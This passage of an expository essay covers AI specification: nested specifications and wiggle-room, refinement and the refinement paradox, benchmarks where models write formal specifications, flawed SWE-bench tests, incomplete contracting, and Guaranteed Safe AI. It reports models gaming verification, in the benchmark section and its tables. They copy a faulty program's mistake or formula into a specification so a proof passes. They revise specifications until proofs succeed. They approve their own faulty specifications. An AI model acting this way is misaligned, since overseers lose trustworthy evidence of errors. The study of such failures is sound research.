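| 4 (a score-function) | Level 3 | The fewer contradictory waiting lists a condition lets through, the higher its score |
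| 3 | Level 2 | "A condition on rules must apply to all clinics alike" |
| 2 | Level 1 | "A rule may use only medical facts and arrival times, and must leave no ties" |
| 1 | Programs | "Most urgent first, and equal urgency in order of arrival" |

Barstad treats a condition on conditions like any other specification, except that the outputs that satisfy it are themselves conditions. Each level can set many requirements for the one below, typically including low wiggle-room.

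The ladder helps only if people can judge the upper levels more easily than the lower ones. That seems true in the clinic, where it is easier to ask for a rule without ties than to design a good rule. One reader of Barstad's proposal suspected it might resemble epicycles, the extra circles astronomers added to keep the Earth at the centre of their models. The comparison is fair if people understand level 4 no better than level 1, because they would still be guessing and the effects of a bad guess would be harder to see.

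### Contradictions between specifications

Barstad extends his test for wiggle-room to the upper levels. Let S be the set of all specifications that an upper level admits. For an input x, collect every output that at least one of them admits:

B(x) = {y : some specification in S admits y for x}.

The upper level has second-level wiggle-room if, for some input, B(x) contains outputs that contradict each other.

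A specification that constrains other specifications can leave freedom even if every specification it allows is strong. Suppose a manager requires only that a rule for ordering patients leave no ties, and staff propose 50 rules that qualify. One orders patients by age, another by arrival time and another by surname, each with a way of breaking ties. Each rule gives exactly one list for any five patients. But five patients can be listed in 120 ways, so the 50 rules may give 50 different lists, any two of which put some pair of patients in opposite orders. DafnyCert could certify every rule as strong, with zero bits of freedom, while the choice between rules leaves log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits.

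If one specification in S admits two contradictory outputs, B(x) contains both, so the higher-level specification also has wiggle-room. It may have wiggle-room even if no specification in S does, because outputs of different specifications may contradict each other.

Each added level can multiply the number of possible behaviours. Suppose the manager's request has 10 readings, each reading has 5 formalisations, and each formalisation is satisfied by 3 programs that behave differently. The request then allows up to 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 behaviours, or fewer if programs from different formalisations behave the same way.

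| Overlap | Different behaviours |
|---|---|
| None | 150 |
| All 50 formalisations share one behaviour, and the rest are different | 101 |
| Each formalisation admits only one behaviour | At most 50 |
| The five formalisations of each reading admit the same three behaviours | At most 30 |
| The five formalisations of each reading admit the same single behaviour | At most 10 |

Without overlap, the total freedom is about 7.2 bits, of which 3.3 come from the choice of reading, 2.3 from the formalisation and 1.6 from the program. Certifying every formalisation as strong removes only the 1.6 bits from the program. In this example, asking the manager what "fair" means could remove more freedom than any work on the programs.

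Barstad proposes using second-level wiggle-room to check whether people's restrictions on score-functions ensure that one with no wiggle-room is likely to be correct. He suggests asking AI systems for two score-functions that obey the restrictions and have no wiggle-room. One must give a high score to an argument for some claim, and the other to an argument against it. If a system finds such a pair, at least one of the score-functions is wrong, so people know that the restrictions are inadequate even if they cannot tell which argument is mistaken.

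### Refinement

Computer scientists have a well-developed method called refinement, in which they start with an abstract specification that is easy to reason about and prove that each more detailed version allows only behaviour that the abstract one allows. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) uses a definition in which b refines a if every trace of b is also a trace of a, where a trace is a record of one possible run.

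In the clinic, "most urgent first" leaves open the order of equally urgent patients. Adding "equal urgency in order of arrival" determines that order, and a particular sorting program also determines how the sorting is done. Each version allows only lists that the previous version allows. The original rule forbids putting a less urgent patient ahead of a more urgent one, so the program's lists never do this, however many versions there are in between.

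Choosing one specification from S works the same way, because every output that satisfies it is already in B(x). If no output in B(x) has a certain fault, no later choice can introduce it.

This reasoning works for faults that a single output has or lacks, but it fails for secrecy. Suppose a program knows a secret digit from 0 to 9 and has to display a digit, and its specification allows any digit, whatever the secret is. Someone who knows only the specification and sees a 7 learns nothing about the secret, since all ten digits remain possible. But a program that displays the secret itself also satisfies the specification.

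There are 10¹⁰ ways to assign a displayed digit to each secret, and the specification allows all of them. Only 10 reveal nothing about the secret, because they always display the same digit. Another 10! = 3,628,800 give each secret a different digit, so anyone who knows the program can work out the secret from the display. The rest reveal some information about the secret.

The refinement paradox is that an implementation can correctly refine a specification and still lose the specification's security. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) credits Jacob with showing this in 1989 and cites Morgan for the name. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* explains that refinement preserves the properties that a specification describes, but not properties of the specification itself. The absence of any mention of the secret is a property of the specification itself,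 so refinement need not preserve it.

The same paper warns that the problem also arises in methods without explicit refinement steps. A specification may treat several stored forms as one value, just as 7 and 07 are the same number. A malicious developer can then use the choice of form to store information and alter later results, and the specification cannot describe the difference.

One way to deal with the paradox is to treat a specification that permits a leak as insecure from the start, as *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* does. The paper also expresses security as a minimum probability, which refinement can raise but not lower. For the digit display, the specification could require each digit to appear with probability 1/10 whatever the secret is. The program would then have to choose the digit at random, so the programmer could no longer choose it, as "display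 any digit" allows. An observer who tried to guess the secret would be wrong 90% of the time.

Another approach accepts only refinements that reveal no more than the specification does. Morgan's "shadow" is the set of values the secret could still have, given what an observer has seen. Under the loose specification for the display, the shadow always contains all ten digits. If the program displays the secret, the shadow shrinks to one digit, so this approach rules out that refinement. *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework* (Kammüller, 2024) uses the idea to derive conditions for secure refinement in a framework for machine-checked security proofs.

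Sometimes the security conditions are strict enough that a specification can be refined without proving security again. *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (2017) studies the small programs that keep other programs on the same machine separate. It proves that security carries over if a refinement adds no new events or state variables. If the refinement adds state variables, only those need a further proof. The specification of the digit display would presumably not meet these security conditions even before refinement.

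Programs that run at the same time are harder to secure. A method designed for one program at a time may leave out the intermediate steps of an operation, which another program may be able to observe. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) gives an example in which a sender cannot infer the receiver's full status from the abstract version but can learn something about it from the implementation. One remedy is to require every indivisible step to preserve secrecy. This is enough if the policy is complete isolation, but many systems need to share some information.

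### Translating prose into formal specifications

Refinement requires an exact starting specification, but most chains of specifications begin with ordinary prose. No proof can show that a formal condition means the same as a sentence, so researchers test translations from prose to formal conditions on examples.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses 189 small programming tasks in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. One task is to remove the element at a given position from a list. The specification needs three conditions: the result is one element shorter, the earlier elements stay the same, and the later ones move up one place. For example, removing the third element of [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5]. The wrong answer [1, 2, 4] breaks only the first condition, [2, 2, 4, 5] breaks only the second, and [1, 2, 4, 4] breaks only the third, so leaving out any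 condition would allow a wrong answer.

The best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote specifications that were neither too weak nor too strict for 52.3% of the tasks, and correct code for 72.6%. It got both right for 41.2%, close to the 38% expected if the two kinds of error were independent. o3 is long outdated, so these figures are now useful mainly as a starting point.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) contains 581 harder tasks based on programming competitions. Models had to write specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The tests included inputs that competitors devised to break each other's programs.

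Their simpler example is finding the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, with −1 as the answer if the number is absent. For 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the answer is 1. A specification that only requires the position to contain a 20 also admits 2 and 3, so it is too weak. One that never allows −1 is too strict, because it rejects the correct answer for 24.

| Model | Passed every test | Failed on something valid | Accepted everything valid but also something invalid |
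|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 17.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 23.4% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 41.3% | 7.6% |

Three open models passed every test on only 21.5% to 25.5% of tasks. The middle column overstates how often models wrote specifications that were too strict, because it also counts specifications that did not compile. Testing with valid examples alone is misleading, since GPT-5.3-Codex would then have scored 76.6% (last column).

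Errors in preconditions complicate the comparison, because a precondition that is too strict makes the specification as a whole too weak. If the precondition wrongly excludes a valid input, programs may do anything with that input.

Many of these mistakes do not come from failing to understand the problem. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems with one correct answer per input for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification. The model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. It was worse at finding its own mistakes. When it judged 191 of its faulty specifications, it approved 49.

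A model that is shown a program while writing its specification may copy the program's mistakes into the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a written requirement and a C program that might be wrong. If the program is wrong, verifying it against a faithful specification should fail. Suppose the requirement is to return the largest number in a list, but the program returns the first. If the specification were "the result is the first number", the program would pass verification and the mistake would go unnoticed.

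With 903 incorrect programs and three models, there were 2,709 attempts.

| Specification written for an incorrect program | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Faithful to the requirement | 25.0% |
| Failed verification but did not match the requirement | 13.6% |
| Passed because it followed the program's mistake | 4.1% |
| Passed because it was too weak to expose the mistake | 2.7% |
| Could not be classified | 18.5% |
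| Not valid in the specification language | 36.1% |

Models approved few wrong programs in this way, but when they did, they more often followed the mistake than wrote a specification that was too weak. GPT-5.5 followed the mistake in 27 of its 33 cases. The 25% could be too high or too low. The automatic classification did not check whether a "faithful" specification also rejected correct outputs, and some of the unclassified specifications were probably good. Wang and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered the results.

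A high pass rate can be just as misleading for correct programs. Models' specifications passed verification in 22.7% of cases when the models saw only the code, and in 18.5% when they also saw the requirement. In one task, the requirement describes a shape that grows by a ring of cells at each step. GPT-5.5 turned that description into a step-by-step definition, and the verifier could not prove that it matched the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1. With only the code, the model copied the formula into the specification, so the proof succeeded at once without testing whether the formula was right.

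Wang and colleagues also let models revise their specifications in response to the verifier. For incorrect programs, the full procedure raised the share of faithful specifications from 25.0% to 29.5%. But GPT-5.5 did best after one round of repair and got worse with further rounds. A failed proof may be evidence that the program is wrong, and a model that keeps changing the specification until the proof succeeds will remove that evidence.

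Tests of a specification can have gaps too. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification that accepted every correct output and rejected every wrong one in its tests, but its precondition accepted none of the required inputs. Every program would therefore satisfy it vacuously. Tests that check only outputs cannot detect this.

Even the reference specification may be wrong. One of the 350 Lean tasks that Nair and colleagues collected is to calculate the area of a triangle from its base and height. Because of a misplaced condition, the benchmark's reference specification constrains the result only when the base is zero. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, it accepts an area of 999. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly required an area of 3, but a comparison with the reference would count this difference against the model.

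Nair and colleagues do not estimate how common such errors are. Of the 469 specifications that did not pass their behavioural tests, 357 had triggered errors in the test software itself. The researchers also found that an automatic search could fail to prove that two obviously equivalent specifications were equivalent, as when one required the result to equal x + y and the other required the result minus x minus y to equal zero. Checking B(x) for contradictions involves similar comparisons, so it may be difficult even when people can write down every specification in S.

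### Builders that make builders

Letting a system propose its own function-builders adds another level, and the restrictions may disappear at that level.

Suppose a system may choose any ten parts from a kit of 20 to make a builder, and a function is a row of five parts, with repeats allowed. There are 184,756 possible builders, and each can express only 10⁵ = 100,000 of the 20⁵ = 3.2 million functions that the full kit can express. But each function uses at most five different parts, so at least 3,003 builders can express it. The system can therefore still produce any of the 3.2 million functions by first choosing a suitable builder.

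A rule about builders excludes a function only if no permitted builder can express it. Suppose one part reads private files, another sends messages, and the rule is that no builder may contain both. This excludes the 137,370 functions that use both parts, whichever permitted builder a system chooses. The rule removes only 4% of the functions, but it prevents a system from combining reading private files with sending messages, whereas limiting each builder to ten parts does not guard against any particular risk.

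Barstad also wants people to compare many sets of restrictions that are strict in different ways, such as one that limits the length of score-functions and another that limits what they can read. If the restrictions work as intended, score-functions that give correct answers to questions people can check should also agree on questions people can't check. This agreement should increase as the restrictions become stricter.

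Agreement between specifications is evidence that they are correct, because correct specifications have to agree and there are usually many ways to be wrong. Barstad argues that people would be misled without noticing only if most of the restrictions failed in the same specific and improbable way.

Agreement between specifications is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when the specifications make mistakes independently. Suppose each specification gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 20% of the time. The table shows the probability that a unanimous answer is correct if all errors are independent, and if there is also a 10% chance of a shared bias that makes every specification wrong.

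| Specifications that agree | Independent errors only | With a 10% chance of a shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% |
| 2 | 94% | 81% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 75% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 49% |

If specifications might share a bias, more agreement among them eventually makes the answer less trustworthy. Ten specifications with independent errors would all be right only about 11% of the time, while ten with a shared bias would agree every time, so unanimous agreement is a reason to suspect a common cause.

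Barstad's prediction that agreement increases with strictness helps somewhat in detecting a shared bias. If loose specifications disagree and stricter ones converge, the restrictions are probably removing errors, whereas a bias present from the start would produce agreement throughout. But a restriction can also introduce a bias. If every set of restrictions relies on reviewers who believe that the two remaining doors in the Monty Hall problem must each have a 50% chance, making the sets stricter may lead them all to the same mistake. Differently worded restrictions are not meaningfully different if they rely on the same people or the same predictions of what people would say.

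The results of Wang and colleagues suggest a more ordinary source of shared bias. All three of their models sometimes adopted the mistake in the program they were shown, so specifications from different models could agree because the models had seen the same faulty program. To get independent translations, someone could show some of the models only the written requirement and the function's format. The drawback at present is that, for correct programs, only 9.3% of the specifications written this way passed verification.

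## What is lost when a specification is tightened

Each condition that people add to a specification may exclude outputs they would have welcomed. Suppose a town council asks an AI system for a plan to shorten the queues at a junction. There are 200 workable plans, and the council has already thought of 20, all harmless. Of the other 180, ten would cause serious harm and ten would be better than any the council has thought of.

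| Specification | Plans admitted | Harmful | Better than any on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any workable plan | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Any workable plan that doesn't raise speeds outside the school | 170 | 2 | 9 |
| Only plans on the council's list | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The list rules out good surprises as well as bad ones, and the council has little need for an AI system that only chooses from the council's own ideas. The rule about the school removes most of the harmful plans and only one of the best. The council had to foresee a kind of harm to write this rule, but not the solutions.

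Whether the remaining risk is worth taking depends on how bad the harm is. Suppose a system picks at random, the ordinary plans are equally good, one of the best plans gains 1 unit over them, and a harmful plan loses h units. With the school rule, the system does better on average than the list if 9 is greater than 2h, so h must be below 4.5. Without the rule, h must be below 1. If a harmful plan would do a hundred times as much damage as one of the best plans does good, the council should keep to its list unless it can recognise a harmful plan before anyone builds it.

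Tightening a specification can make outputs worse even when it excludes nothing useful, because models follow long lists of requirements less reliably and sometimes answer less accurately in an enforced format.

### Tests that reject correct work

People can also make a specification too strict by accident. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a fault or missing feature and changes the code, and the change must pass a set of tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models had often failed to solve. In at least 82 of them (59.4%), flawed tests rejected correct solutions.

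Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the whole set. If their tests rejected every correct solution, a flawless programmer would score at most 83.6%. The true limit is probably higher, because a flawed test may reject only some correct solutions. The 59.4% is also a poor guide to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI audited problems that models tended to fail, and faulty tests are one reason models fail.

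Tests like these can reward memorization over skill. Suppose a description asks for a new search function, and the tests call it by a name that appears only in the original programmers' solution. A model working only from the description has to guess the name, but one trained on the solution may reproduce it. The audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

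An overly strict specification can go unnoticed for longer than a weak one. Someone may eventually notice the harm if a weak specification allows a harmful output, but a good output rejected under a strict specification looks like an ordinary failure by the model. People discover the mistake only if they examine what the tests rejected.

### Why people leave gaps in contracts

Economists and lawyers have long studied agreements that don't cover every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function to a contract between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. A complete contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts rarely come close. Even a seemingly complete agreement, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday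 for $200, doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

Some gaps in contracts are unavoidable, because people can't think of every circumstance or always describe one clearly enough for a court to recognise it. Other gaps save money. Suppose it costs $50 to draft a clause about hurricanes, a hurricane ruins one delivery in 1,000, and the resulting dispute costs $2,000. The clause saves an average of $2 per delivery, so it is well worth writing for 100 deliveries but not for one. By the same reasoning, a company whose assistant handles a million requests should state far more conditions than a person who makes one request.

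People may also leave a contract term open because they expect to know more later. They can plan to renegotiate, or rely on a judge who will have better information when a dispute arises. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see a parallel in developers who release a system and revise its rewards afterwards. The developers must weigh the risk of releasing a system with poor rewards against the drawbacks of waiting until they can write better ones.

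Adding a term can make a contract worse. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may therefore lead to better teaching, although it rewards neither activity. A garage that pays mechanics for each repair encourages them to recommend repairs that customers don't need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this result to self-driving cars. Because speed is easier to reward than cooperation with other drivers, it may be better to reward speed less strongly than engineers could.

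When a contract doesn't cover a situation, someone still has to decide what to do. In the economic theory, this authority should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract have the larger effect on joint profit. If that party is the agent, the best solution may be to sell the agent the business, so that the agent bears the consequences of every decision. The equivalent for an AI system would be to use people's true values as its reward, but nobody knows how to write those down. A partial version is to include wider results in the reward. For example, if a system labels photographs on a social network, developers could reward it for the network's growth and for avoiding bad publicity, as well as for accurate labels.

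### What fills the gaps between people

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, someone puts a vase of water in its path. The robot receives a reward for moving boxes but no penalty for breaking vases, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk round the vase.

A human contract differs in that it includes implied terms. The worker knows that if she breaks the vase, she may lose her job, get a bad reputation or have to pay for it, and she would probably feel guilty. Courts and social norms supply these terms, and both parties know roughly what they are, so the employer can write a short contract and trust the worker to take reasonable care. The worker can also trust that she won't have to finish the job if the employer locks her out.

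This arrangement excludes many harmful actions that nobody listed, while leaving the worker free to find a better way of moving boxes. Writing the norms into a reward function would not do the same, because they depend so much on context. Breaking the vase may be the right choice if the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, but it may not be if the vase is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think a full list of such norms is no more feasible than a complete contract. They conjecture that any robust solution will need systems that can consult norms outside their own rewards.

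Language models have since gained some of this ability from human writing, and they often meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. But the worker avoids the vase both because she knows the norm and because she has something to lose, and it is unclear what would serve as the second reason for a model.

Courts have another advantage over people who write specifications because they can wait until after the event to decide. A judge then has only a few facts to weigh about the particular vase and boxes, and can order the worker to pay. Waiting doesn't work if the harm is too large for anyone to pay for or undo.

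### Bounding only the harms

One way to handle severe harms is to specify them in advance and leave everything else open. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes how a system's outputs would affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks outputs against the specification using the world model. The verifier may fully prove safety or only prove that the probability of harm is below some limit.

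The world model is necessary because the harm from an output usually depends on its consequences. "Open valve 3" is harmless in one factory and disastrous in another. Let W be the set of descriptions of the world that the model treats as possible, and let ε be the highest acceptable probability of harm. The admitted set is then

A(x) = {y : the probability of harm from y is at most ε for every w in W}.

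Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* recommends specifying the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, instead of trying to specify everything people value. Requiring only the absence of a catastrophe leaves the system free to choose among all the safe outputs. Dalrymple works on this approach under the name Safeguarded AI.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that the world model can be inexact as long as every claim in it is true. For example, a model might contain only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That is enough to prove that the temperature won't reach 60, even though nobody can predict its exact value.

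Inexact models exclude safe outputs along with dangerous ones. Suppose a greenhouse must never get hotter than 45°C, and three safe heating plans would produce peaks of 34, 38 and 42°C. If the model is accurate to within 2 degrees, the verifier can approve all three. If it is accurate only to within 5 degrees, the third plan might reach 47°C, so the verifier rejects it. If it is accurate only to within 12 degrees, the verifier rejects all three and approves only leaving the heating off. If the greenhouse must also stay above 10°C but might fall to 5°C without heating, that option fails too and the specification is infeasible.

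A backup system can restore some of the freedom. Ammann describes a powerful controller running a process while a simpler, more cautious one stands by. The verifier only has to look a couple of steps ahead and prove that the cautious controller could still bring the process back to safety. It doesn't have to prove that the powerful controller will always be safe. In the greenhouse, this might allow a plan that nobody could verify for a whole season, provided the cautious controller could cut the heating in time. The method requires a safe state to return to and enough time to reach it.

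Leaving details out of a specification is also risky, because those details can carry unwanted content. Ammann proposes proving that a solution is unique as well as correct. The system could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which leaves it at most one bit of freedom. A less strict option is to limit the entropy of the system's choice. If 1,024 designs are acceptable, a uniformly random choice among them has 10 bits of entropy, and a limit of 3 bits would allow a uniformly random choice among only eight.

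Either remedy gives up much of the benefit of specifying only harms. It is easy to imagine a unique solution for a sorting program, but not for a junction or a cancer drug. A commenter on Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used such systems only where they could prove both correctness and uniqueness, which seems the right question.

### Whether a safe specification permits anything useful

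A commenter on Skalse's forum post about *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* doubted that any safety specification could be both achievable and sufficient, giving the example of influence on people's minds. Good and harmful conversations can both radically change someone's ideas, so a specification would have to allow the good ones and exclude the harmful ones. The commenter didn't expect this to be much easier than specifying human values in full.

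The commenter also objected that a system required to be safe under many possible specifications at once might be paralysed. It might do nothing, as in the greenhouse, or keep the world on whichever path looked least harmful. That path might not be a good one, because a safety specification describes what to avoid, not what people want.

Dalrymple agreed that doing nothing is the most likely way for the approach to fail. He also thought that, until someone solves the harder problem of specifying values, very capable systems should not influence people's minds except through the agreed results of their work, which would rule out a general-purpose chatbot of that ability. But he argued that people could specify some ambitious and valuable tasks without leaving the system unable to act. His example was robots that install solar panels without damaging animals or irreversibly affecting existing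 structures, and that talk to people only through a tightly structured script. He accepted that such tasks might not be enough to end the period of greatest danger from AI.

Even this task requires some judgement about which animals count. If "animals" includes insects, a robot that digs a single hole will probably break the rule, so the specification permits almost no installation. If it covers only animals above a certain size, someone has to choose the size. But engineers and ecologists can settle such questions for solar panels far more easily than anyone could define a healthy influence on a person's mind. The reply therefore seems persuasive for tasks like this, though it doesn't address the objection about general-purpose systems.

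To avoid the least harmful path, Dalrymple suggested requiring only that risk stay below a reasonable threshold, such as one catastrophe per millennium, and penalising the system for constraining the future more than its goal requires. The commenter replied that most ways of staying below the threshold might still be very undesirable. The penalty could also do harm, because people want many things to remain true that no specification mentions. Dalrymple also suggested limiting the system's goals to a set period, but the commenter pointed out that this seems to remove any guarantee about what happens afterwards.

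A threshold of one catastrophe per millennium is also stricter than it may sound. If 1,000 systems share it equally, each can cause at most one per million years. Even one system operating alone, acting once a second, takes about 32 billion actions in a millennium, so its average risk per action has to be below 1 in 32 billion. Engineers would struggle to show that their world model was anywhere near that reliable, and a proof that uses the model can't make up for its errors.

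Another commenter on Skalse's post raised this dependence on the world model. Skalse answered that useful guarantees don't require a perfectly accurate model, and cited cryptography and the formal verification of aircraft controllers. People could also monitor the system's surroundings and switch it to a safe mode if the model seemed to be wrong, which helps when the error becomes visible before the harm does.

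Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, made a broader criticism in the comments on Ammann's post. He complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI in general to argue that it is important. He called the approach vaporware and asked for a demonstration. Ammann claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it will certainly succeed or deal with every risk from AI.

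One of Ammann's examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which the researchers approximated with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but it had no proven limit on its error. A rough model can therefore produce good performance in a closed domain without being accurate enough to guarantee it.

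### Reach and wiggle-room

Barstad accepts that his proposal has a similar limit, since reducing a score-function's wiggle-room may also reduce its reach, so that it settles fewer questions. For instance, a score-function could reject any argument that contains an ambiguous term. This would exclude many misleading arguments, but also sound arguments about subjects that have no precise vocabulary.

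Suppose people test three sets of rules on 100 yes-or-no questions, with the following invented results.

| Arguments may use | High score for one side only | High scores for both sides | High score for neither side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Only terms with agreed definitions | 38 | 2 | 60 |
| Only steps that a computer can check | 15 | 0 | 85 |

The first set of rules gives the most one-sided answers, but its 30 contradictions are a reason to distrust the other 60 answers. The last set gives only 15 one-sided answers, probably nearly all about mathematics or software. The middle set is a compromise, but its two contradictions show that its rules can still give a high score to a false conclusion. That risk may be acceptable for questions about medicine, but probably not for deciding whether a superintelligent system is safe.

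People can still address part of a question that a tightened specification excludes by asking a narrower one. "Should the town build a bypass?" contains words, such as "should", that people understand differently. "Would the bypass cut the average journey by at least five minutes?" is easier to define, though it still requires a prediction. But answering the second question doesn't settle the first, because residents may also care about noise, cost and the woodland on the route. If the council treats the answer as a decision, it is again relying on a score that omits things people value.

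Barstad also suggests that an argument can be indirect. If reviewers accept that a program gives only correct answers to a certain kind of question, they can accept each answer without following how the program found it, so one argument could settle thousands of questions. This helps only in subjects where people can already define a correct answer.

Barstad thinks low wiggle-room may be achievable in fields such as mathematics and computer science and hard to achieve elsewhere. He doesn't think this defeats the method, since he intends it as an intermediate step towards systems that people have better reasons to trust, and a small share of all arguments might be enough for that. Like Dalrymple with his solar panels, he is relying on some tasks being both important and narrow enough to specify. Showing that a program does what its designers claim is a plausible candidate, provided the claim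 is precise, such as "this program sorts every list" rather than "this program will act in people's interests".
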